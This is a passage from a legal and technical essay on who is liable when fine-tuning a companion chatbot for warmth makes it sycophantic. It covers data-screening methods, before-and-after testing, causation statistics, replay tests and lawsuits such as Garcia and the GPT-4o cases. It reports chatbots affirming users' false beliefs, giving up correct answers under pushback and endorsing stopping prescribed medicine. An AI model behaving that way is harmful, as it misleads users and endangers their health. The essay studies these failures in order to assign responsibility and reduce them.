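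The limit can't be purely relative to the original model either, because that model may already be too agreeable. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three openly documented models with repeated objections to their answers on math and medicine. The finished models gave up correct answers at rates of 43% to 68%. A studio that started from one of these could match the original exactly and still have a dangerous companion. It makes sense to add an absolute limit for the most serious errors, such as endorsing a plan to stop prescribed medicine. Even if a model makes no such error in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

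### Screening the training data

Some methods can flag risky training examples before the company tunes the model. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. As a model reads or writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can find a sycophancy direction by comparing the numbers for flattering answers with those for independent ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* did this with 450 questions, each paired with one answer that agreed with the user and one that didn't. The two answers differed only in their final letter, A or B.

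Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested the screening method from the persona vectors work alongside several others. It scores each training example like this:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the user's message, y is the answer in the training file, y′ is the answer the model would have given anyway, a is the model's internal activity and v is the trait's direction. A high score means the training answer lies further along the trait's direction than the model's own answer, so training on it is likely to push the model toward the trait.

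Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 142 seconds, so a file of 3,667 answers, the size used in the *Nature* study, would take about nine minutes. A cruder version that skips the model's own answer took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, or about three and a half minutes for a file that size. A more thorough method, which estimates how each example would change the weights, took 1,170 seconds per 1,000, or about 72 minutes for the file. Larger models would take longer, but computing time is probably not a good reason to skip the step.

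To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues built training files in which half the examples were bad, including some with bad medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait. The fast methods worked well when the bad examples resembled the behavior being tested, but became unreliable when the examples differed greatly from it, as when mistakes in math problems made a model more malicious in general.

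Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, looked for risky examples in harmless-looking data. They trained one reference model to be harmful and another to be safer, then scored each example by which of the two it would move a model towards. After training on the 1,000 riskiest examples from one collection, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 71% of test requests, against 2.6% after training on the 1,000 safest. Scores from a model with 8 billion weights also worked for one with 32 billion, so a studio could screen its data with a small open model. But the reference models add to the cost, and the method predicts compliance with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues did not test it on sycophancy or accuracy.

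Warmth tuning is hard for all these methods because the training file may contain no bad examples to remove. A similar problem arises in preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that randomly removing more than 70% of one large data set left sycophancy unchanged. The signal was spread thinly across the whole set. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, had more success by leaving such data unchanged and penalising the model during training whenever it relied on its internal sycophancy signal. This method requires control of the training process, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

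Screening is therefore an easy way to catch bad examples, but a clean result doesn't show that the tuned model will be safe. In the heart tablets case, the studio's file of kind and accurate answers might well have passed the screening.

### Monitoring after release

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows why the earlier version should be ready to run. The company watched early use for two days and decided by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. An operator that relies on a studio's model can change its own prompt just as quickly, but it can restore the previous model only if someone has kept it available.

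A companion company should rerun the test whenever the base model, the tuning, the prompt or the memory feature changes. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and a test of single messages wouldn't detect that. The company also needs to check a sample of real conversations, with proper privacy protection, for cases where the chatbot agreed with dangerous plans. It can't rely on complaints alone, because users have little reason to complain when the chatbot has just told them they're right.

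### Who can carry out each step

| Step | Base-model provider | Studio | App operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | Yes | With open weights; otherwise only its version and saved answers | Only if it knows which base model the studio used and can obtain it |
| Screen the training file | In hosted tuning; not with open weights | Yes, using a small open model if necessary | Only if the studio shares the file |
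| Compare the two models | In hosted tuning | Yes | If it has access to both |
| Test with the app's own prompt | Only if the operator shares it | Only if the operator shares it | Yes |
| Review users' conversations | Only those that pass through its service, if its terms allow | Only if the operator shares them | Yes |

The studio is best placed to run the main comparison, and the operator is best placed to test the finished app. The operator can do this without the training file. Han and Takahashi compared other people's fine-tuned models with the originals without relying on the full training recipes, and an operator could do the same with questions about medicine and grief. A hosted provider has both the training file and the model's internals, so it could screen more thoroughly than a customer can, whether or not the law requires it to.

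### Testing and reasonable care

In a negligence claim, common practice is evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, but it isn't conclusive. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the tugs' owners liable even though most of the industry didn't supply radios either. A studio could likewise be careless not to test for sycophancy, even if few of its competitors do.

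Courts also weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm. If testing the model before and after fine-tuning cost the studio $5,000, the test would be worth running if it cut the chance of a single $400,000 loss by more than 1.25 percentage points. Courts rarely make this exact calculation, but skipping an inexpensive test for a serious danger is hard to justify.

The release date matters a great deal because before May 2025 a small studio could plausibly say it had never heard of the problem. Since then, OpenAI has publicly described the failure and *Nature* has published a test that others can copy. A studio that releases a warm companion model in late 2026 without testing it on a single question containing a false belief would have a weak defence. American courts generally don't allow a claimant to prove negligence by pointing to safety measures the defendant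 took after the harm, so OpenAI's later improvements are less useful against OpenAI itself. Those improvements may still help show what other companies could have known.

The evidence for the newer methods is much weaker. There is no agreed pass mark for sycophancy, and nobody has shown that data screening prevents the errors that come from warmth tuning. A court is therefore more likely to expect a simple comparison of the original and friendlier models than an analysis of their internal activity, at least from a small studio. It might expect more of a large provider that already uses such methods.

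Testing also creates records. If a studio measured a rise in medical errors and released the model anyway, a claimant could use the results as evidence that it knew of the danger. Skipping a test to avoid creating such evidence is a poor strategy if a reasonable company would have run it, because the failure to test can itself be the breach. Passing a test helps the defence only to the extent that the test covered the danger that caused the harm. In the heart tablets case, a good score on trivia would not help the studio, but a good score on several hundred questions from grieving users with mistaken ideas about their medicine could be strong evidence of care.

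## Proving that the tuning caused the harm

Even if the studio was careless, the widower in the heart tablets case can recover damages only if he proves that the tuning caused the chatbot's false answer and that the false answer caused his injury. He has to prove each on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. Statistics can settle much of the dispute about what caused the answer, because an expert who has both the original and tuned models can put his question to them again. Nobody can rerun his decision, so to prove that the answer caused his injury, he has to rely on ordinary evidence about what he did and why.

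### The attributable fraction

Take a model that gets 12% of questions wrong before tuning and 19.4% after. In 1,000 answers, the tuned model makes 194 errors where the original would have made 120. The extra 74 are 38% of the tuned model's errors. This share is the attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = (t − o) ÷ t = 1 − o ÷ t

Here t is the tuned model's error rate and o is the original's. Epidemiologists call t ÷ o the relative risk. The fraction exceeds one half only when the tuned model's error rate is more than double the original's.

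The average result in the *Nature* study falls short of that. Ibrahim and colleagues found an average relative rise in errors of 60.3%, which gives a fraction of 1 − 1 ÷ 1.603, or about 38%. A claimant with no other evidence would probably lose, because most of the warm models' errors would have happened anyway. The average gap of 7.43 points can give a much higher or lower fraction, depending on how often the original model was wrong:

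| Original error rate | Tuned error rate | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (lowest in the study) | 11.43% | 65% |
| 7.43% | 14.86% | 50% |
| 12% | 19.43% | 38% |
| 35% (highest in the study) | 42.43% | 17.5% |

A claimant has reason to be wary of the 65% figure, which assumes that tuning adds the full 7.43 points even to a model that is rarely wrong. The regression behind the 7.43 figure assumes instead that tuning multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.53. On that assumption, an error rate of 4% rises only to about 6%, and the share of errors attributable to tuning can't exceed 35% at any starting rate.

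The averages for messages like the widower's don't strengthen his case either. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief, so the fraction attributable to the tuning is only 29%. The gap in percentage points was wider than for plain questions, but the original models also made more errors when users stated false beliefs.

### Why the fraction can be too low

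Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the supposed cause, given that both did happen. This is close to what a court wants to know. If nothing else differs between the two groups, the probability of necessity (PN) lies within these limits:

(t − o) ÷ t ≤ PN ≤ min(t, 1 − o) ÷ t

The left side is the attributable fraction, or zero if the tuned model makes fewer errors. It equals the probability of necessity only if tuning never corrects an error the original model would have made. If tuning corrects some of those errors, the fraction is a lower bound on that probability.

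Suppose the tuned model newly fails 10% of the questions and newly passes 2.6%, so the error rate rises from 12% to 19.4%. The new failures make up 10 ÷ 19.4, or 52%, of its errors, while the attributable fraction is still 38%, and that difference could decide a case. But the calculation works only if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, and chatbots usually don't.

*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) explains that splitting the questions into groups can also raise the lower bound. On a test that is half medicine and half trivia, for example, tuning might raise the medical error rate from 10% to 40% but cut the trivia error rate from 20% to 10%. The overall error rate then rises from 15% to 25%, which gives a lower bound of 40%. Treating the two halves separately raises the bound to 60%, because the improvement in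 trivia no longer offsets the damage in medicine. For the medical questions alone the bound is 75%, the figure closest to the widower's case.

*The Probability of Causation* (2017) warns that scientific evidence about groups can give, at best, a range for the probability of causation in an individual case. That is enough for a claimant if the bottom of the range is above one half.

### How courts treat a doubling of risk

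American courts have faced this problem mainly in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. In 1995, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, 43 F.3d 1311, a federal appeals court applied California law to claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. About one baby in a thousand has a limb defect of the kind at issue whether or not the mother took the drug. The court therefore required evidence that the rate was more than two in a thousand among babies whose mothers took it, and said that a smaller increase "actually tends to disprove legal causation". A California appeals court took the same approach in 2015 in *Cooper v. Takeda*, a case about a diabetes drug and bladder cancer. According to a passage quoted on Schachtman Law, a defence lawyer's blog, the studies in that case put the increase at 2.54 to 6.97 times.

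Other courts are more flexible. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, describes considerable disagreement over whether a doubled risk is essential. One court weighed a doubled risk with the other evidence and denied that it was a "password" to proving causation. The newer *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) revises or rewrites all the earlier guides and adds one on artificial intelligence, so it is a good starting point for a lawyer preparing a case. English judges have been warier. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, Lord Rodger said in the Supreme Court that courts should not follow the Court of Appeal's guidance that a doubled risk proves causation.

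The *Daubert* court admitted that its rule would produce unjust results. A product that raises the risk of an injury by 80% causes almost half of those injuries among its users, but none of the injured users can recover on the statistics alone. If the product raises the risk by 110%, all of them may recover, including the many who would have been injured anyway.

Green and colleagues also list the assumptions behind the doubling rule. The study must be sound, and the claimant must resemble the people in it. The product must not protect some people while harming others, and it must not interact with another cause. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes a stricter version of the rule, in which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must exceed two.

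A claimant can sometimes succeed with a smaller increase by ruling out other explanations. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease for which genetics accounts for half of the background cases. If the claimant doesn't have the genes, a relative risk above 1.5 might be enough. The same reasoning could work for chatbots. Suppose half of the original model's 12% error rate comes from facts it never learned, and tests show that both models can state the facts about the widower's tablets correctly. Subtracting those six points from both rates leaves 6% for the original model and 13.4% for the tuned one, which raises the fraction of the tuned model's errors attributable to tuning from 38% to 55%.

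### The replay test

The widower can test his own conversation instead of relying on averages. In a replay test, an expert runs the conversation, up to the message about the tablets, through the original and the tuned model, say 100 times each, with the same system prompt and settings. Markers who don't know which model wrote each reply then count how many agree that he can stop.

If the original model agrees in 3 runs and the tuned model in 41, the attributable fraction is 38 ÷ 41, or 93%. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk is about 4.4 to 43. Even the lower end gives an attributable fraction of 77%, so this result would pass the stricter version of the doubling rule.

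If the original agrees in 30 of 100 runs and the tuned model again in 41, the fraction is 27%, but the difference could be due to chance. Running each model 1,000 times would narrow the estimate to roughly 18% to 35%. That would clearly show that the tuning had an effect, but probably not one large enough for the man to win on this evidence.

A replay is stronger evidence than a drug study because an expert can rerun the conversation with the claimant's own words, whereas a doctor can't repeat a patient's week without the drug. Nobody has to ask whether the claimant resembles the people in a study. The expert also chooses which model receives the conversation, so hidden differences between two groups of users can't explain the result.

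The attributable fraction counts only the tuned model's excess agreements, which makes it the safer measure, although it is formally a lower bound. Because the replies are random, the man's lawyer could argue instead that if the original model agrees in only 30 runs out of 100, there was a 70% chance that it would have corrected him on the day, so the tuning probably made the difference. But the same reasoning would give 70% even if the tuned model also agreed in exactly 30 runs and the tuning had therefore changed nothing.

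The expert should vary the weights and the system prompt separately. Suppose the operator's prompt told the chatbot to be especially gentle, and the expert also tries a plain version with that instruction removed. The four combinations might give these numbers of agreeing replies per 100:

| | Plain prompt | Operator's warm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2 | 3 |
| Tuned weights | 20 | 41 |

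With the warm prompt in place, the tuning accounts for 38 of the 41 agreeing replies, or 93%. With the tuned weights in place, the warm prompt accounts for 21 of the 41, or 51%. The shares add up to more than 100% because many of the replies needed both the tuning and the prompt. Green and colleagues describe a similar interaction in lung cancer, where smoking multiplies the risk by about 10, asbestos by about 5, and both together by 50 to 60. The studio and the operator could therefore each be a cause of the same answer, and their percentage shares of fault are a separate question.

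An expert who runs a replay would still have to satisfy the judge that the method is reliable. The *Daubert* court was suspicious of research done only for a lawsuit, though it made an exception for forensic fields such as fingerprint analysis. The expert can reduce the risk of rejection by following a published procedure, like the one in the *Nature* study, and setting the marking rules before seeing any replies.

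### Mistakes in replays and missing records

The choice of starting point can distort a replay. By the time the man mentioned his tablets, the tuned model may already have spent an hour agreeing with him. If the expert gives the original model that whole conversation, with the agreeable replies presented as its own, it may continue in the same style, which would understate the tuning's effect. Starting from the man's first message avoids this, but the original model's replies would be different, and he might have responded differently to them. Another language model can play his part, as in the longer tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, though the defence will object that the model isn't him. It makes sense to run both versions and report both results.

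Stored memories cause a similar problem. Many companion apps save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, and the tuned model may have written those notes. A note such as "he finds his tablets pointless" could make even the original model more likely to agree. The expert needs the notes as they were on the day, and should also run the test without them.

A single replay proves almost nothing, because the app picks each word partly at random. Even if the original model agrees only 3% of the time, an expert who runs it 20 times has a 46% chance of seeing it agree at least once. A defendant could show a jury that one reply as proof that the original was just as bad. Both sides should therefore have to disclose all their runs.

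The expert also needs the models. With open weights, anyone who kept the files can run the test years later. With a hosted service, the studio may lose access to both the base model and the tuned one when the provider retires the base model. The next best evidence is answers saved from the studio's own tests. Without them, the man may have only published averages, which probably won't be enough to prove that the tuning caused the harm.

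Sometimes the operator has lost the record of which model a user was talking to. When exposure is uncertain, *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) multiplies the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure took place, given the known outcome. Suppose the operator was rolling out the tuned model gradually and half its users still had the original. The man has a screenshot of the false answer but can't show which model wrote it. The tuned model gives that answer 41 times in 100 and the original 3 times, so the chance that it came from the tuned model is 41 ÷ 44, or 93%. Multiplying by the attributable fraction, also 93%, gives 86%, so the man would still have a strong case.

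If the conversation itself is gone, a court has to decide from the man's testimony whether the chatbot ever gave the answer, and an expert can replay only a reconstruction. His lawyer should therefore write to all three companies as soon as possible and ask them to keep:

- the exact version of the base model, the tuned weights and the training file
- the system prompt, stored memories and sampling settings in use on the day
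- the full conversation, with times, and any safety filters that acted on it

The man should keep his phone and export his chats as well.

In American federal courts, a company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records through lack of reasonable care and nobody can replace them, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavorable to the company. A base-model provider that is not being sued usually has no duty to preserve records until it receives a subpoena, so if a claimant waits, the provider may already have lawfully retired the model.

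### Comparison with the original as a legal rule

*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a rule for dividing liability, chiefly under European law. If the unmodified model does not produce the harmful output, "at least not with statistical significance", the customer that modified it is liable and the provider is not. If the unmodified model does produce it in a statistically significant number of cases, the provider is liable. If both contributed, both may be liable for the whole loss, and the injured person could then collect from either.

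One of Hacker and Holweg's examples is close to the heart tablets case. A company tunes a chatbot on human feedback, leaves out the warning signs of a mental health crisis, and the chatbot gives suicidal advice. They conclude that the original provider is not liable, assuming it no longer controls the model and gave adequate instructions.

The rule is sensible when the original is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In between, statistical significance is a poor test because it depends on how many runs the expert does. Suppose the original agrees with the widower 3% of the time. With 20 runs, the expert has a 54% chance of seeing no agreement, which would clear the provider. With several hundred runs, the expert could show beyond serious doubt that the rate is above zero, and the provider could become liable for an answer that was 93% attributable to the tuning. A court would do better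 to ask how much of the answer is attributable to the tuning and how uncertain that estimate is.

The rule also compares only two models, so it can miss the effect of an operator's prompt. Hacker and Holweg recognise that prompts and context shape a model's output, and the four-way comparison is a natural extension of their idea. A comparison can also show where an error came from without showing that anyone was careless. A provider may know that its base model becomes sycophantic after harmless-looking tuning, and it couldn't rebut a claim that it should have warned its customers just by showing that the untuned model did well.

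The comparison is impossible if nobody has kept the original model. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where providers would deposit reference copies of their models. If a provider had not deposited a copy, the law could presume that its model was defective or that the provider was at fault. The provider would then have to show that the original does not produce the harmful output, either with documents or by letting a neutral expert examine the model in confidence. They accept that the presumption would need new legislation, which in Europe would add to the presumptions of defect and causation already in product liability law.

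Storing the models would be fairly easy, since one with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. Security is a bigger worry, because a central store would attract anyone hoping to steal the most capable closed models. Copies held by the provider and sealed by an independent auditor could serve the same purpose. The deposit would also have to include the software and settings needed to run the model, or experts would argue about whether they had reproduced it properly.

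A larger weakness is that the presumption applies only to the provider. If the studio had deleted its tuned weights, nobody could run the replay, yet the studio might benefit from the presumption against the provider. Hacker and Holweg also suggest a voluntary registry for companies that modify models, but it would record only each model's main features. A fairer law would put the same pressure on the studio to keep its weights and on the operator to keep its prompts and logs.

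### From the false answer to the injury

Even if the replay gives 93%, the man must still show reliance, meaning that the answer led him to stop taking the tablets. The defence has a good argument that he might have stopped anyway, because he told the chatbot he was already sure that stopping would be safe.

The chatbot's answer should be compared with what the original model would probably have written, which is a sympathetic correction. The next question is whether that correction would have changed his mind. Pharmacy records and the number of tablets left in the packet can show when he stopped taking them. If he had been missing doses for a week before the conversation, his claim may well fail. If he had taken them faithfully for years and stopped that evening, a jury could easily infer that the chatbot's answer mattered. Green and colleagues note that a claimant may not need scientific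 evidence of causation when the effect closely follows the cause. Messages to relatives might also help, as might earlier occasions when he followed or ignored the chatbot's advice.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the general point that a sycophantic reply can make people surer of themselves, but can't show what a grieving man would do about his medicine.

He also needs a cardiologist to say that stopping the tablets made him ill. The cardiologist would try to rule out other causes, such as the natural progress of the disease. If stopping the tablets only brought forward a decline that was coming anyway, the man may recover damages for the time he lost but probably not the full $400,000.

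Each link in this chain adds uncertainty. Suppose there is a 93% chance that the tuning caused the answer, a 70% chance that the answer made him stop, and a 70% chance that stopping made him ill. Every link is more likely than not, but the chance that all three hold is 46%. American juries usually decide each element separately, so he could still win. A judge or a settlement negotiator may look at the whole chain and give him less.

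The companies may also argue that the man's own choice to follow the advice broke the chain of causation. A deliberate act by someone other than the defendant can do that, especially if it was unexpected. But the most predictable response to advice is to follow it, and careless tuning is dangerous because users may follow bad advice. His choice is therefore unlikely to defeat the claim completely, though a jury may still find that he was careless to trust a chatbot over his doctor and reduce his damages.

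Causation is harder to prove when the harm is suicide. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that ended the responsibility of anyone who had contributed earlier. They made exceptions where the defendant's wrong had left the person unable to control the impulse, or where the defendant had a special duty to prevent suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does. Some courts now ask only whether the death was foreseeable. A company whose users regularly tell its companion chatbot that they want to die would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a suicide.

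Even then, the family must prove that the person would probably not have died when they did if the chatbot had answered as the original model would have. A replay can show that the original would have urged the person to call a crisis line, but not whether they would have called. The family doesn't have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause, and a history of depression doesn't defeat the claim by itself. But that history gives the defence another explanation for the death, so the last conversations and how soon the death followed them are likely to matter more than any error rate.

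## When the companion app is liable to its user

The operator of a companion app is the easiest of the three companies to sue, because it dealt with the user directly and put its own name on the chatbot. A negligence claim over a false and dangerous answer has a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. A product liability claim is less certain, since American judges disagree about whether a chatbot is a product and have long refused to treat books as defective for containing false information.

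### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The Middle District of Florida issued an early and much-discussed ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.ai in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted within a couple of months and felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. He left his basketball team, and a therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. He found it five days later, exchanged final messages with the character and died by suicide. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google.

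The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. When deciding such a request, an American judge assumes that the facts the claimant alleges are true and considers only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including those against Google, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

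Garcia objected to things the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app didn't check ages, had no way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. The judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The judge relied partly on a Florida case against Lyft, in which a court treated the company's app as a product because the claimant blamed the app's design for distracting a driver.

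In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls this division nonsensical. He argues that nobody can discuss a defect in such an app without discussing what the app tells people, and that an app's design is part of its maker's expression. He would limit product liability to physical goods.

The ruling came from one trial judge applying Florida law, doesn't bind other courts, and decided only that the claims could continue. In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

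### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The claims against OpenAI are more directly about warmth tuning, because the claimants name sycophancy itself as a design fault. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first of these suits in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. Seven more followed on 6 November. All eight concern GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025, the month of the update that OpenAI withdrew. The claimants blame, among other features, "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", a memory that stores intimate details, and mannerisms that suggest human empathy. They plead design defect and failure to warn, both in strict liability and in negligence.

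In the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge brought twelve such suits together on 3 February 2026. He paused them all, including any argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a trial judge was assigned. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the claimants, filed three more suits that it expected to join the proceeding.

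In a related federal case, Emily Lyons represents the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the court to halt the case because a state court was already hearing a similar one. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, Courthouse News reported. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he had substantial doubt that the state case, which concerns the mother's death, would resolve the claims about the son's. The February and April rulings concern where and when judges will hear these cases and leave open whether sycophancy is a defect.

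A companion operator would probably raise defences like those in OpenAI's first formal answer to the Raines. According to AllMind's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its rules on age and self-harm, that its terms limited its liability, that Section 230 protected it, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

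Two newer suits resemble the heart tablets case more closely. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT gave him wrong medical advice, often couched in spiritual guidance, and that he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, a couple allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. Because both suits concern false or dangerous medical content, they may test the line drawn in *Garcia* more severely than *Garcia* did.

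Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general also sued the company on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. The eight cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent, and they accuse the company of falsely calling its product "trustworthy and reliable".

### False words and defective products

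A user would benefit greatly if the court treated the chatbot as a product, because strict liability doesn't require proof that the operator was careless. It also generally applies to every company that sells the product, including one that bought the faulty part from another company. In the heart tablets case, the operator couldn't avoid liability by showing that the studio had done the tuning. Some states protect sellers who played no part in the design, but an operator that writes the system prompt has contributed to the design. Product liability requires injury to a person or damage to property other than the product, so a user who only lost money on the chatbot's investment advice would need a different claim.

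The operator's best defence is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 federal appeals court decision. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court held that the publisher was not strictly liable because product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. They also held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. An operator would argue that its chatbot's answer about the tablets should be treated the same way as an error in a book.

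The same court had reached the opposite result for aeronautical charts. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned an airliner that crashed while approaching Las Vegas. The approach chart showed the route from above and from the side, in two drawings that appeared to use the same scale but didn't. Although the figures were correct, the court upheld a finding that the chart was defective because the drawings could mislead a pilot. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the chart's maker was liable even though the error was in the government's landing procedure, which the chart reproduced correctly. The *Winter* court explained that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom book was more like a book on how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might fall into the same category as charts.

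A companion chatbot resembles the mushroom book in that it gives advice in ordinary sentences, which a reader can weigh and reject. It resembles the chart in that a company builds it to specification, can measure how often it is wrong and supplies it for people to act on. The publisher in *Winter* bought finished copies of the book from a British firm and neither wrote nor edited it. A chatbot operator is little like a distributor of someone else's book, because its own system writes each answer for one user when he asks.

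The user's best reply to *Winter*, and to Goldman, is probably that he is complaining about the chatbot's tendency to agree, not about an idea. A replay test can measure that tendency, whereas nobody could separate the mushroom book from its sentences. If the tuned model agrees with a dangerous belief far more often than the original, the difference lies in the weights, which were changed by training a company chose. The argument's weakness is that the extra agreement is a fault only if the belief is false, so a judge still has to evaluate what the chatbot wrote. That is easy with heart tablets and much harder when a chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel with his sister. Courts may therefore accept the argument for medical facts and reject it for most personal advice.

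### Whether a warm design is defective

If the app is a product, the user has to show that its design was defective. The rules vary by state:

- Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger.
- Florida puts the emphasis on whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, though an alternative design is still useful evidence there.
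- California allows either approach. When the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

California's rule helps users because it puts the burden of proof on the operator, which has the test results and conversation logs. The consumer-expectations approach could favor either side, because most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but few would guess that a chatbot becomes less reliable when they say they are sad. Ibrahim and colleagues found this in their warm models.

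Warmth has real benefits, and an operator would be right to say so. A friendly chatbot may comfort a lonely person when nobody else is awake, and that person may be more willing to describe a problem to it. But the design the company sold should be compared with the safer one it could have sold. If the safer design is just as comforting, comfort doesn't count in favor of the dangerous one.

The heart tablets case illustrates the comparison. In the invented replay, the agreement rate was 41% for the product as sold, 20% with a plain prompt and 3% for the original model with the gentle prompt. Suppose that each year 2,000 of the app's users say they want to stop a necessary medicine, that one in 200 of those the app agrees with is seriously harmed as a result, and that the average loss is $400,000.

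| Design | Users who get agreement | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, gentle prompt (as sold) | 820 | $1,640,000 |
| Tuned model, plain prompt | 400 | $800,000 |
| Original model, gentle prompt | 60 | $120,000 |

Going back to the original model would prevent losses of $1.52 million a year, or $15.20 per user if the app has 100,000 users. A user who loves the app could easily value its warmer manner at more than that, so the original model isn't obviously the better choice. A lawyer who argues that the operator should have sold a colder chatbot is therefore trying to prove more than he needs to.

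A narrower change is a much better alternative design. The operator could keep the tuned model for ordinary conversation and use the original model for medical questions, or instruct the chatbot to stay kind but never endorse stopping a prescribed drug. Either change would keep nearly all of the warmth and might remove most of the danger. Pulipaka and colleagues used a prompt to make GPT-6-Astra less sycophantic without making it colder, which suggests that this can work, and changing a prompt costs almost nothing.

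The operator has several answers to this. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't try their prompt on a model already tuned for warmth. An alternative that makes the chatbot dismissive could drive away a desperate user, which can also cause harm. Even the original model may not be a safe substitute, because a warm prompt alone can lower accuracy. The user's expert should therefore build the proposed alternative and run it on the actual conversation. If it corrects the man in 97 runs out of 100 and independent readers find it equally kind, the operator will struggle to defend the chatbot it sold.

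The dispute over why warm models make more errors has little effect on the companion app's liability to its user. If Shi and colleagues are right about the cause, a model tuned on better conversations would be another workable alternative.

### Duty of care

A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether the app is a product, since a company can also be careless in providing a service. The user must first show that the operator owed them a duty of care. In *Garcia*, the defendants relied on a Florida rule that people normally have no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken that person into custody. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical control over her son. The judge found a duty on the broader ground that releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk of harm, which the defendants were in a position to control.

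A duty to the widower is easier to establish. He didn't set out to hurt himself, so the suicide rule doesn't apply, and wrong advice about medicine is an obvious way for a chatbot to injure its user. His case is also simpler than that of a stranger attacked by a user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known what a gunman at Florida State University was planning and had no duty to warn. An operator can't make that argument when its user has just typed that he intends to stop taking his heart tablets.

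But he is an adult, and *Garcia* concerned a child. Courts expect adults to look after themselves to some extent, and a judge might hold that a general entertainment app has no duty to supervise their medical decisions. The operator's position is weaker if it recruits bereaved people or promises emotional support, because it then knows who is likely to rely on it. It is weaker still if the operator knows about a particular user's condition. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the law firm Edelson goes further and pleads negligent entrustment, the wrong of giving something dangerous, usually a car or gun, to someone likely to misuse it.

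### Warnings and disclaimers

Almost every chatbot carries a notice that it can make mistakes. Whether the notice protects the operator depends on its content and on the legal claim.

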